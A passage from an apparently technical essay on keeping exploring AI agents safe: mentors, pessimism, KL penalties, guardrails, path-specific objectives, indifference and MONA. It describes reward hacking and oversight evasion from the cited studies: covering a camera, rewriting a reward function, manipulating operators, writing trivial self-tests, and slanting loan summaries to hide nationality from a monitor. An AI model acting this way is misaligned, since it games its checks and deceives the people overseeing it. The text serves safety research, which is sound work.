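Whether the written reason led to the action is a question about causal structure. The reason may cause the action, as in one graph, or a disposition from training may cause both, as in another, with the reason having no effect on the action. The two graphs can predict the same transcripts, just as graphs A and B predicted the same plant records, so reading more transcripts may not show which graph is correct.

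Researchers could instead delete the sentence about scoring, or replace it with one that gives a different reason, and let the model continue from there. If the model probes just as often, the sentence probably didn't lead it to probe. If it probes less, the sentence probably had some influence, unless the model took the replacement as an instruction.

Even this test covers only what the model has written down. In Astra's best runs on ARC-AGI-3, the harness carried forward a reasoning state that ARC Prize could not see. If researchers edited only such a system's visible notes and its behaviour stayed the same, the reason for the probe might still be in the hidden state.

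## Can caution or a trusted mentor make exploration safe?

Designers can restrict an agent's experiments without knowing why it would run them. They can have it hand risky choices to a mentor, a trusted person or policy that picks an action when the agent asks. They can also make it plan for bad outcomes it thinks unlikely, or penalise it for behaving differently from someone they trust. None of these measures changes the agent's goals. They help only if the mentor or the data supplies knowledge the agent would otherwise get by experimenting.

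### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee in response to their own theorem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so, whether about the environment or about the mentor's policy. Let G(m, k) be the information that the agent, *k* steps ago, expected to gain from *m* steps of mentoring. Its probability of deferring now is

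Σ_m Σ_k 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min(1, (η/m) · G(m, k))

where *k* runs from 0 to *m* − 1 and η sets how readily the agent asks. Lessons of one step get half of the total weight, lessons of two steps a sixth and lessons of three steps a twelfth. Looking back *k* steps keeps a long lesson going, because an agent that wanted ten steps of guidance three steps ago still has a reason to defer.

If Mentee's discount factor is constant, the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero because, like BayesExp, it has only a finite amount to learn. Under the same condition, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's would be from the same point, minus a gap that shrinks to zero over time.

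Mentee can also do better than its mentor. In the grid experiment where the asymptotically optimal agents fell into traps, the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Mentee began with equal credence in each of 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentor policies, since the mentor might allow any of 15 sets of directions in each of the 100 cells. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more reward on average than the mentor and the other three agents. Its main weakness was that it was slow to return to a dispenser when the mentor sometimes led it away.

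The mentor only has to avoid causing the harm the designers fear; it doesn't have to be good at the task or able to explain what is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think letting a mentor veto actions would be better if the mentor could recognise the dangerous ones. But people may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions only because they would never think of it, and may not recognise it when an agent begins it.

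In return, the agent gives up learning what its mentor never shows it. If the engineer at the plant never opens the valve, Mentee eventually works this out and no longer expects to learn anything about the valve by asking her.

Mentee may still open the valve itself. When it isn't deferring, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected reward under its credences, and that policy can include experiments. With a credence of 0.2 in graph A and a discount factor of 0.9, Mentee would open the valve at any risk of ruin below 10.7%. A tiny credence could likewise lead it to hold a sheet of paper in front of its camera. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that it may destroy itself while exploiting because it generalises badly. But bad generalisation doesn't seem to be the only problem, because an agent with perfectly accurate credences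 would take the same gamble. The performance guarantee doesn't rule this out either, since a mentor put in charge of a wrecked plant could do no better than Mentee.

### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent cautious even when it acts for itself. Their agent ranks its models by credence and takes them from the top until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models:

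max over π of [ min over ν in the top set of V^π_ν ]

Suppose that A and B are the only models. Under B, opening the valve loses a step of routine work, however patient the agent is, so the agent opens it only if its credence in A exceeds β. With β = 0.95, the break-even credence is 95%, compared with 9.1% for the Bayes-optimal agent. Similarly, the agent tests its camera only if its credence in the proximal hypothesis exceeds 95%. Without this rule, a credence of one in 50,000 could have been enough.

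An agent this cautious would learn little alone, so it also has a mentor. At each step it draws one environment and one mentor policy at random according to its credences, and calculates the value that policy would achieve in that environment. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Suppose that the agent has a credence of 0.2 in A and is sure that the engineer would open the valve and keep using it if it worked. If values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1, her policy has value 1 under A and the agent's routine job has value 0.5. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it is below the difference of 0.5 with probability 0.25, so the agent defers with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% at each step. Once she has opened the valve and the output has risen,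 the agent can open it too.

As with Mentee, the probability of deferring tends to zero and the agent's value at least catches up with the mentor's. The new result concerns unprecedented events, meaning events that have never happened in the agent's history. Take any such event E that a program with limited time and memory can recognise. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

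1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

Here μ_E is an environment that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, and w(μ_E) is the agent's starting credence in it. The proof resembles the dogmatic prior argument, in which the threat of endless zero reward keeps an agent from leaving its routine. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish μ_E from the true environment. If β is high enough, μ_E stays in the top set, so the worst-case value of causing E is 0, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

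The designers don't have to anticipate the disaster, but they have to set β high enough. If w(μ_E) is one in a thousand, β = 0.99999 gives 99% assurance and β = 0.999 gives none. Under a simplicity prior, an event that takes longer to describe has a lower w(μ_E), so the guarantee is weakest for complicated disasters. Cohen and Hutter note that a period under the mentor's control could raise the agent's credence in the true environment before the agent starts acting alone. But this doesn't change the ratio between its credence in μ_E and its credence in the true environment, so an initially obscure danger stays obscure.

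The rule also applies equally to good and bad novelties. A record output or a new kind of repair is as unprecedented as an explosion, so a very pessimistic agent will leave all of them to its mentor.

The mentor has to be safe in situations that the agent has created, as well as in familiar ones. In one of the paper's examples, a mentor picks heads or tails with a fair coin, heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, and an observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices are biased. Yet by the theorem, for high β the agent probably won't make the choice that first convinces the observer, so the mentor usually makes it, on a step when the agent defers. A disaster that builds up gradually could happen in the same way, with the agent bringing the plant close to disaster and the engineer unknowingly taking the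 last step.

### Delegating to avoid traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) sets a harder standard than catching up with a mentor. It compares the agent with a policy that knew the environment from the start, and counts every loss along the way. Without help, no agent can do well by this standard if there are traps. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 at every step and another leads to zero reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever rule it uses, it will do badly in at least one of the two possible worlds. If an advisor who never enters traps presses a button once, the agent learns which one is safe.

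Kosoy's advisor must meet two conditions in every state. It must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and it must, with probability above some fixed ε, take an action that is best in the long run. Mentee does not require the second condition, so its mentor could be mediocre everywhere.

Each of the agent's hypotheses combines an environment with a policy for the advisor that meets both conditions in that environment. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and follows the best policy for it, much like a Thompson sampler. Before each action, the agent delegates if, under at least one remaining hypothesis, the advisor would never take that action here. If the advisor then takes the action, the agent rules out every such hypothesis. The agent also discards hypotheses whose credence falls too low, since otherwise a far-fetched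 one could keep it delegating forever.

With N hypotheses, discount factor g and rewards rescaled so that the best possible value is at most 1, the agent's regret is at most a constant times

[ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + number of actions) · (τ + 1) · (1 − g) ]^(1/4)

where τ measures how much recoverable mistakes can lose. The bound tends to zero as *g* approaches 1. If *g* rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the agent plans about a hundred times further ahead, the bound on its average loss per step falls by a factor of about 3.2, and the number of delegations grows by about the same factor.

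The bound's dependence on N is a serious problem for an agent that is unsure of causal structure. For the 29,281 graphs on five variables, the bound would be uninformative unless the agent planned more than 10²⁶ steps ahead, even if every other factor were 1. The bound may be far too pessimistic, since it is only an upper limit and Kosoy expects other kinds of bound to be possible. The proof also requires finite numbers of states and actions, a state the agent can see and a discount factor fixed in advance. An upstream pressure that lasts from one step to the next is part of the state, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that can't see it.

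### Staying close to a trusted policy

Asking for help at every doubtful step is impractical for a system that writes thousands of words a minute. Developers of language models have commonly used KL regularisation instead, which penalises the model for moving away from a base policy. The base policy is usually a model trained to predict human text. If R is the reward and λ the strength of the penalty, training maximises

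expected R − λ · KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

where the KL divergence is the average, over what the new policy does, of log(new probability / base probability). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective, which gives each output *y* a probability proportional to

base probability of y · exp(R(y)/λ)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets KL-penalized RL as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. If an output has a base probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, while all others have a reward of 0, a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 raises its probability to about 0.7%, and λ = 0.1 raises it to about 96%. An output that the base policy never produces still has probability zero.

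This last property makes the method attractive for safety. If the base policy were the engineer herself and she would never cover the camera, the agent would never cover it either. But developers have no formula for what a person would do, so they use an imitator that predicts it as the base policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this undermines the protection. A good imitator gives reasonable probability to everything the engineer does, but it may also give some to things she would never do, because it can't rule them out. An agent that copied the imitator exactly could therefore have an infinite KL divergence from the engineer, even though its divergence from the imitator would be zero.

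The main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. The imitator is an ideal Bayesian that considers every computable theory of how the trusted people behave and gives more credence to theories with shorter programs. For each theory, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event E, then predicts that people will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. The variant's program is only slightly longer, because specifying E, the reward and a search for a good policy takes few extra bits. If the variant needs 30 extra bits, it starts with at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's credence. Since E has never happened, no amount of data on human behaviour can reduce that share.

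After E, the agent can act as if the variant were true. This requires a total KL divergence of at most about 30 bits (21 nats), however long the agent continues. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the paper proves that in any environment the required number of bits grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

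The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward exists within a small KL budget, but not that training would find it. That policy is dangerous only if nearly maximal reward requires something like seizing the reward channel. Limiting total variation distance instead, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the base policy's, doesn't help. The only actions that become more likely under that limit are the ones that maximise reward, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

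### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another model scored the student's replies for positive sentiment, and that score was the agent's reward. Unmodified Mixtral was also the base policy. Each conversation was 256 tokens (short pieces of text) long, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for each one.

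With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence produced a steady reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After several, the base model, Mixtral, also predicted more silence, so continuing required little further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour but couldn't maintain it. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

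With a divergence budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds to a student's remarks with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved further than that from the people it was meant to resemble. Their estimate is a plausible guess about the training data. Lengthening the conversations spread the same budget over more tokens, but silence became no rarer at 10 nats and more common at 20. This suggests that developers should limit the total divergence and not just the average per token.

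The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event, and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. Cohen and colleagues say the systems they used were too weak to show the full effect.

### An imitator that admits doubt

Their remedy again relies on the mentor. The imitator keeps a set of credible models of the mentor, and includes a model if its credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of that model and all the more credible ones. It then gives each action the lowest probability that the action has under any model in the set. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.7 that the engineer opens the valve and 0.3 that she leaves it shut, and another gives 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator then opens the valve with probability 0.4, leaves it shut with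 probability 0.3, and asks her with the remaining probability of 0.3.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model never leaves the set. In that case, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. An agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore also within that budget of the mentor, and it cannot take an action that the mentor would never take.

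This protects only against things the mentor never does. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent could still regularly do something she does once in 22,000 cases. She must also be available for questions. The probability of asking tends to zero because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. But this allows a probability of 1/√t at step *t*, or about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues add that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far an agent can surpass people, and that nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator.

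### A bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to a guardrail, a separate check that rejects an action if it is too likely to cause harm. The guardrail selects a set of credible theories of the world with the same α rule, then takes the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. If α is less than δ times the starting credence in the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds this estimate.

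Suppose the guardrail gives credence 0.6 to graph A, 0.3 to graph B and 0.1 to graph C. Opening the valve is harmless under A and B, but under C it bursts a pipe half the time. The average probability of harm is 5%. With α = 0.05, C is in the set and the bound is 50%. With α = 0.2, C drops out and the bound is zero. If C is true and started with a credence of 0.1, α would have to be below 0.001 for 99% assurance. At that level the guardrail would also have to account for many false theories that would lead it to block harmless actions.

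In a simulation that showed this difficulty, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options whose average rewards it had to learn, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, so the theoretical bound brought no clear practical gain. Even a guardrail that used the true theory had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk carry about a 93% chance of an explosion.

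Bengio and colleagues also consider tampering with the record of harm. Under one theory, the data show when harm has occurred, and under another, they show when someone has recorded it. These are the distal and proximal hypotheses again. They fit the data equally well until the first error in the record, after which the evidence favours the second theory. Before then, a small enough α probably keeps both theories in the set. If tampering counts as a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before the agent has learned anything from it. Here, unlike in the camera example, the agent's inability to tell the hypotheses apart helps the designers.

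The guardrail doesn't need a mentor for each decision, but it needs data on harm, and the paper leaves collecting that data to future work. The paper suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might make the guardrail less overcautious.

### What the hypotheses must contain

An agent can be unsure of the causal graph and keep all of these guarantees, but the proofs apply only if the true graph is among its hypotheses. Mentee and the pessimistic agent can consider a class of computable environments so large that it almost certainly includes the truth, but nobody can calculate the resulting credences, so a practical system has to use a shorter list. If that list contains only A and B, and the real danger is a pipe that bursts on the tenth opening, even an extremely pessimistic agent has no model that would make it ask the mentor before the tenth.

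The theorems about mentors also assume that the mentor's policy depends only on what the agent has seen, which is doubtful under causal uncertainty. Suppose graph B is true, so the pressure drives the output and the valve does nothing. The pressure now varies, and the engineer has a gauge that the agent can't read. She opens the valve only when the pressure is high, so the output is high every time she opens it. The agent counts each opening as an intervention, as if it had chosen the day itself, and after five of them its credence in A has risen from 1/2 to 32/33. It then opens the valve on its own and gets high output only half the time.

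She could prevent this error by showing the agent her gauge, if she knew the pressure mattered. She could also open the valve on days chosen by coin flip, which would make her demonstrations as informative as the agent's own experiments. But if opening it at the wrong pressure were dangerous, she would be taking the risk the agent was trying to avoid by deferring to her.

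## Can the motive to tamper be removed?

An agent that has a mentor or plans for the worst case will test its reward channel less readily, but it could still benefit from the result. Other designs try to remove this benefit by changing how the agent scores its plans, so that it would gain nothing from knowing how its reward channel works or how to influence its overseer. In an influence diagram, this means removing the directed path from the agent's decision, through the thing it might tamper with, to its utility. But the designers prove that the path is absent from a diagram they drew themselves, and an agent unsure of causal structure may assign some probability to a different diagram.

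### Scoring plans with today's reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, from tampering with the information that goes into it. The paper illustrates the first kind with a grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two tiles that reverse the sign of the reward for rocks and for diamonds. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both rewards positive, then collects everything.

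Let S_t be the state of the world at step *t*, and Θ_t the settings of the reward function at that step. An ordinary agent that is planning at step *k* maximises the expected sum, over later steps, of

R(S_t; Θ_t)

In current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that the paper traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent maximises the sum of

R(S_t; Θ_k)

It therefore scores every future state with the function it has while it is planning. This removes the path

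action → later reward function → reward

Rewriting the program would still produce bigger numbers tomorrow, but those numbers don't count in today's plan.

The agent may care about the later function for another reason. If it expects to choose tomorrow's actions by tomorrow's function, there is still a path

action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward

An agent that takes this into account tries to preserve its present function. In the grid world, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe another version, which plans as if it would always choose actions using its present function, although it won't. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

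Both versions can still gain by tampering with the information, because the path

action → camera → observation → reward

remains. In a second grid world, the agent can tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and today's reward function counts the pictures as diamonds. If the agent needs the same camera to find its way, it has some reason to keep the lens clear. It has no such reason if the reward function gets its images from a separate camera.

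One remedy is to reward the agent based on what it believes about the world instead of what the camera shows. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures knows that the goal area is still empty, so it gets no reward for them. This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs and those beliefs are about diamonds, not merely images. A model trained to predict observations will represent the diamonds only if they sometimes affect those observations.

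Everitt and colleagues also examine uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent's actions can't change the goal it should expect to infer. They point out that such an agent may still want to learn about its goal faster, and might forcefully interrogate the user to do so.

### Leaving one effect out of the calculation

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from the observation that some parts of the world are both easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. They call these parts delicate, and a person's political beliefs are an example. Instead of rewarding the agent for the right beliefs, they make it ignore whatever it could gain by changing them. If Z is the delicate variable and *ā* is some default action, the score of an action *a* is

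the expected utility of *a*, with Z set to the value it would have had under *ā*

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The person's position is delicate, so the new agent calculates as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did. By that calculation, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it didn't seek.

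Farquhar and colleagues say that a penalty for pushing would work just as well here, but their method is for cases where nobody knows what penalty to set. They tested it on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, treating users' tastes as delicate. Tastes changed more slowly than with an ordinary recommender, and the recommender was almost as accurate. But tastes still drifted, even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the motive to change something protects it only if it is unlikely to change by accident.

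The score is also hard to calculate. It combines what happens under two different actions, but any one run of the world contains only one of them. Over more than one time step, no experiment can measure the path-specific effect, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are special cases of their method. Current-reward-function optimisation, for example, treats the reward function as delicate and holds it at its present value.

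### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a family of methods with three aims. The first is to make a reward depend on some event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. The second is to make the agent behave as if an event could never happen. The third is to replace the agent's reward function and have the agent act beforehand as if it didn't expect the change.

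Compensating the agent is a simple way to remove its motive to change an event's probability. Suppose the engineer may switch the agent to another task. The agent expects a future reward of 5 if she leaves it alone and 2 if she switches it. A bonus of 3 for being switched makes the two rewards equal, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) instead separates the model in which the agent learns from the one in which it plans, and edits the planning model. There is always an edit that makes the agent indifferent to a chosen variable. In the extreme case, designers can delete every utility node, but then the agent's behaviour has no connection with its reward. It is harder to find an edit that leaves the agent useful.

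### Counting only the near future

An agent that counts fewer future rewards has less to gain from any discovery, so a shorter horizon discourages both opening the valve and holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. But at every horizon, the agent needs far less credence to try the paper than to open the valve, because the paper takes so little time from its work. If routine work earns a reward of 0.5, a failed attempt with the paper loses 0.01, and the agent counts only the present step, it needs 50% credence in graph A to open the valve but only 2% credence in the proximal hypothesis to try the paper. Shortening the horizon therefore can't stop the tampering without also stopping the useful test, so designers have to add something else.

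Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, add a sealed room containing a human operator and the computer that runs the agent. The agent exchanges text with the operator, who gives it rewards, and it tries to maximise only the rewards of the current episode. If the operator goes to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for every remaining step is 0. The agent could persuade the operator to do something outside, but its rewards for the episode would already be fixed. In their diagram, no path leads from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards it tries to maximise.

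Like Mentee, the agent defers to a human mentor more often when it expects to learn more, but it defers for whole episodes. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The agent can still deceive the operator inside the room, because a convincing answer earns as much reward as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, and expect designers to fix it by trial and error.

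*MONA* describes a training method of the same name, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the agent on the reward for each step by itself, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later:

immediate reward + approval

Suppose the engineer at the plant has a credence of 0.2 in graph A and a discount factor of 0.9. She expects the future to be worth 5.4 after the agent tests the valve and 4.5 after it does a step of routine work. If these estimates are added to the agent's immediate expected reward as approval, testing scores 0.2 + 5.4 = 5.6 and routine work scores 0.5 + 4.5 = 5. The agent therefore opens the valve, even though it counts only one step of reward. The engineer would not give such approval to covering the camera.

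The paper proves that when the agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on the present state, reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards. An ordinary agent also has a control incentive on all later states and rewards.

### What happened in the MONA experiments

The researchers compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. The first used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on 649 programming problems, with another 500 held back for evaluation. The model first wrote ten tests, which a second model graded for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its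 program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on independent tests. The result held over ten runs of each method, though the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

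The ordinary agent did better than this without alerting the monitor, by describing the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The third setting was the grid with two blocks and a camera. An agent that received good approval and planned one step ahead pushed in a single block, as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for most of the tampering.

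Another experiment shows that the protection can easily fail. The researchers gave each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the copy's decision to set the approval, instead of asking for an opinion about the summary. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would make the rewarded decision, and nationality again affected the outcome. The overseer has to base approval on what it expects to happen, before anyone has seen the result.

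The method does not prevent tampering that takes a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent could also make a bad plan sound good to the person who approves it.

### Predicting without acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that isn't an agent. To reduce the risk that it starts to influence the world, it would have a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, or would answer only counterfactual queries, such as what would happen to the plant if nobody read the answer. One intended use is research into how to build even smarter AI systems safely.

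If a system only predicts, somebody else must run the experiments. At the plant, it would stay unsure between graphs A and B until someone opened the valve, but it could help the engineer choose a test. Opening the valve on a random day would yield about 0.31 bits of information on average. The engineer would get one bit by waiting until the valve is shut and the output is low, then opening the valve before the pressure changes.

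The engineer has to weigh the harm that each experiment might do herself, because the ranking reflects only the number of bits it would yield. If the system were equally unsure about the distal and proximal hypotheses, covering a camera would also yield one bit. If the developers let another program run whichever experiment ranks highest, the two programs together would form a knowledge-seeking agent, even if the predictor alone had no goals.

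### If the agent doubts the diagram

We can examine these designs with a test of our own, which extends the published graphical criteria. Let D be the designers' diagram, in which the path to tampering is missing, and let T be a rival in which it exists. Draw one diagram with every arrow from both, and add a hidden "which graph" node with an arrow to each variable whose equation differs between them. Then look for a directed path from the agent's decision, through the thing it might tamper with, to its utility. If the agent's credence in T is *q*, tampering gains it G under T, and trying loses it *c* under D, the agent should tamper when

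q · G > (1 − q) · c

Any path in T is also in the joined diagram, so a design passes the test only if the way it calculates utility rules out every such T, whatever the agent believes about the world.

Cohen and colleagues recognised that the sealed room isn't enough on its own to remove the motive to tamper. As with the camera, a distal and a proximal hypothesis both fit the agent's history. The reward is the number the operator enters under the distal hypothesis, D, and the number in the computer's memory under the proximal one, T. Somebody might change the number in memory after the episode. The joined diagram has a path from the agent's words through the operator and the outside world to the memory cell, so the agent may have a reason to manipulate the operator into changing it. They also warn that a diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

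Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the agent's prior. Each of its models has a limited amount of memory for working out what happens during an episode, and every extra memory cell multiplies the model's starting weight by a number β below 1. A model in which the outside world affects the current rewards should need more cells. With β = 1/2, needing 20 more cells than the true model cuts a model's starting weight by a factor of about a million. The agent also plans with only its most probable model, so a less probable one doesn't affect its choices, however much reward it predicts. But if T becomes the most probable model, the agent acts as if T were certain.

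The probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models provably approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful model uses more memory than the true one. The reported evidence for this is that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, which is only loosely related to the assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover the agent's early episodes.

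Current-reward-function optimisation does better on one point, because the agent's program fixes the formula for its utility, so no belief about the world can add an arrow from the later reward function directly to utility. But the proof also assumes that nothing else in the world responds to the reward function. That may be false since, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent might rewrite its function to convince others that it will cooperate. Suppose that under T, a neighbouring plant reads the agent's program and sends the agent spare power if the program rewards sharing. If this would raise output by 0.1 a step for 100 steps, and rewriting the program loses 0.01, the agent expects to gain by rewriting it whenever its credence in T is above about 0.1%.

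A path-specific objective can remove this motive too. If the designers treat the reward function as delicate, the agent plans as if the function would take its default value, whoever might read it. Uncertainty about the arrows into or out of a delicate variable therefore doesn't restore the motive to change it. The method can fail if the designers leave a variable off the delicate list. Suppose they protect the engineer's opinions but forget the staff rota, and a more lenient colleague would raise approval from 0.5 to 0.9. If the agent has a 10% credence that its scheduling requests affect the rota, a request gains it 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 on average, so a request that loses it 0.01 is still worth making. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide what the variables should be.

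Compensation can give the agent a new reason to investigate. The agent in the earlier example expected 5 if the engineer left it alone. Suppose it had a credence of 0.2 in T, under which being left alone is worth 9, and 0.8 in D, under which it is worth 4. The bonus makes being switched worth 5 under both. The agent would therefore want to stop the engineer from switching it if it learned that T was true, but would want her to switch it if it learned that D was true. If it could influence her, learning which was true would be worth 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 − 5 = 0.8. To remove this incentive, the designers would have to recalculate the bonus whenever the agent's credences changed.

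MONA is different because it is a training method. Training strengthens whatever earns immediate reward and approval, regardless of what the model believes, so the relevant diagram is the true one for the training process. If the approval depends on outcomes, as it did with the frozen copy, the path exists even if the designers left it out of their diagram. The method also doesn't guarantee what goals the trained model will have, and the MONA paper acknowledges that a model may pursue tampering over several steps for reasons that this training did not give it.

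For Scientist AI, the worrying rival causal model is one in which an answer changes what people do and the developers then score the answer against the result. A self-fulfilling prediction would score well. A training objective that is independent of the world's response removes this path, but the developers have to keep it independent each time they retrain the system on new data.

### What the agent can no longer do

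The designs differ in how much useful experimentation they allow. An agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation opens the valve in the same circumstances as before. It may waste some effort, because the version that accepts correction doesn't prepare to be corrected. In the grid world, it might spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them to make room for diamonds.

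Path-specific objectives also allow the valve test, as long as the valve isn't delicate. In the recommender simulation, they added less than 15% to the training time. The main loss is whatever the agent could have achieved through the delicate variable. In the ice cream example, this was 9 of the 10 units of reward, which the designers were happy to give up. The loss would be more serious if a tutor ignored the benefits of making a subject interesting because its designers had treated the pupil's interests as delicate.

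The agent in the sealed room can't open the valve and see the result within an episode. It could recommend the test and hear the outcome in a later episode, but its reward would depend on how convincing the recommendation was at the time. The design is also far from practical, because the agent has to consider models of the entire world. Scientist AI also gives up direct experiments, so its progress on questions that records can't settle would depend on how quickly people could run the tests.

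With MONA, the agent opens the valve only if the overseer sees why the answer would be useful. The agent can still do better than a person. The paper proves that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn from the resulting state, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert. But the agent wouldn't learn a strategy whose benefits nobody can foresee, such as move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which professionals first took for a mistake.

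The researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct tampering before it caused catastrophic harm. That advice is less convincing after the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying to understand how a scorer worked.
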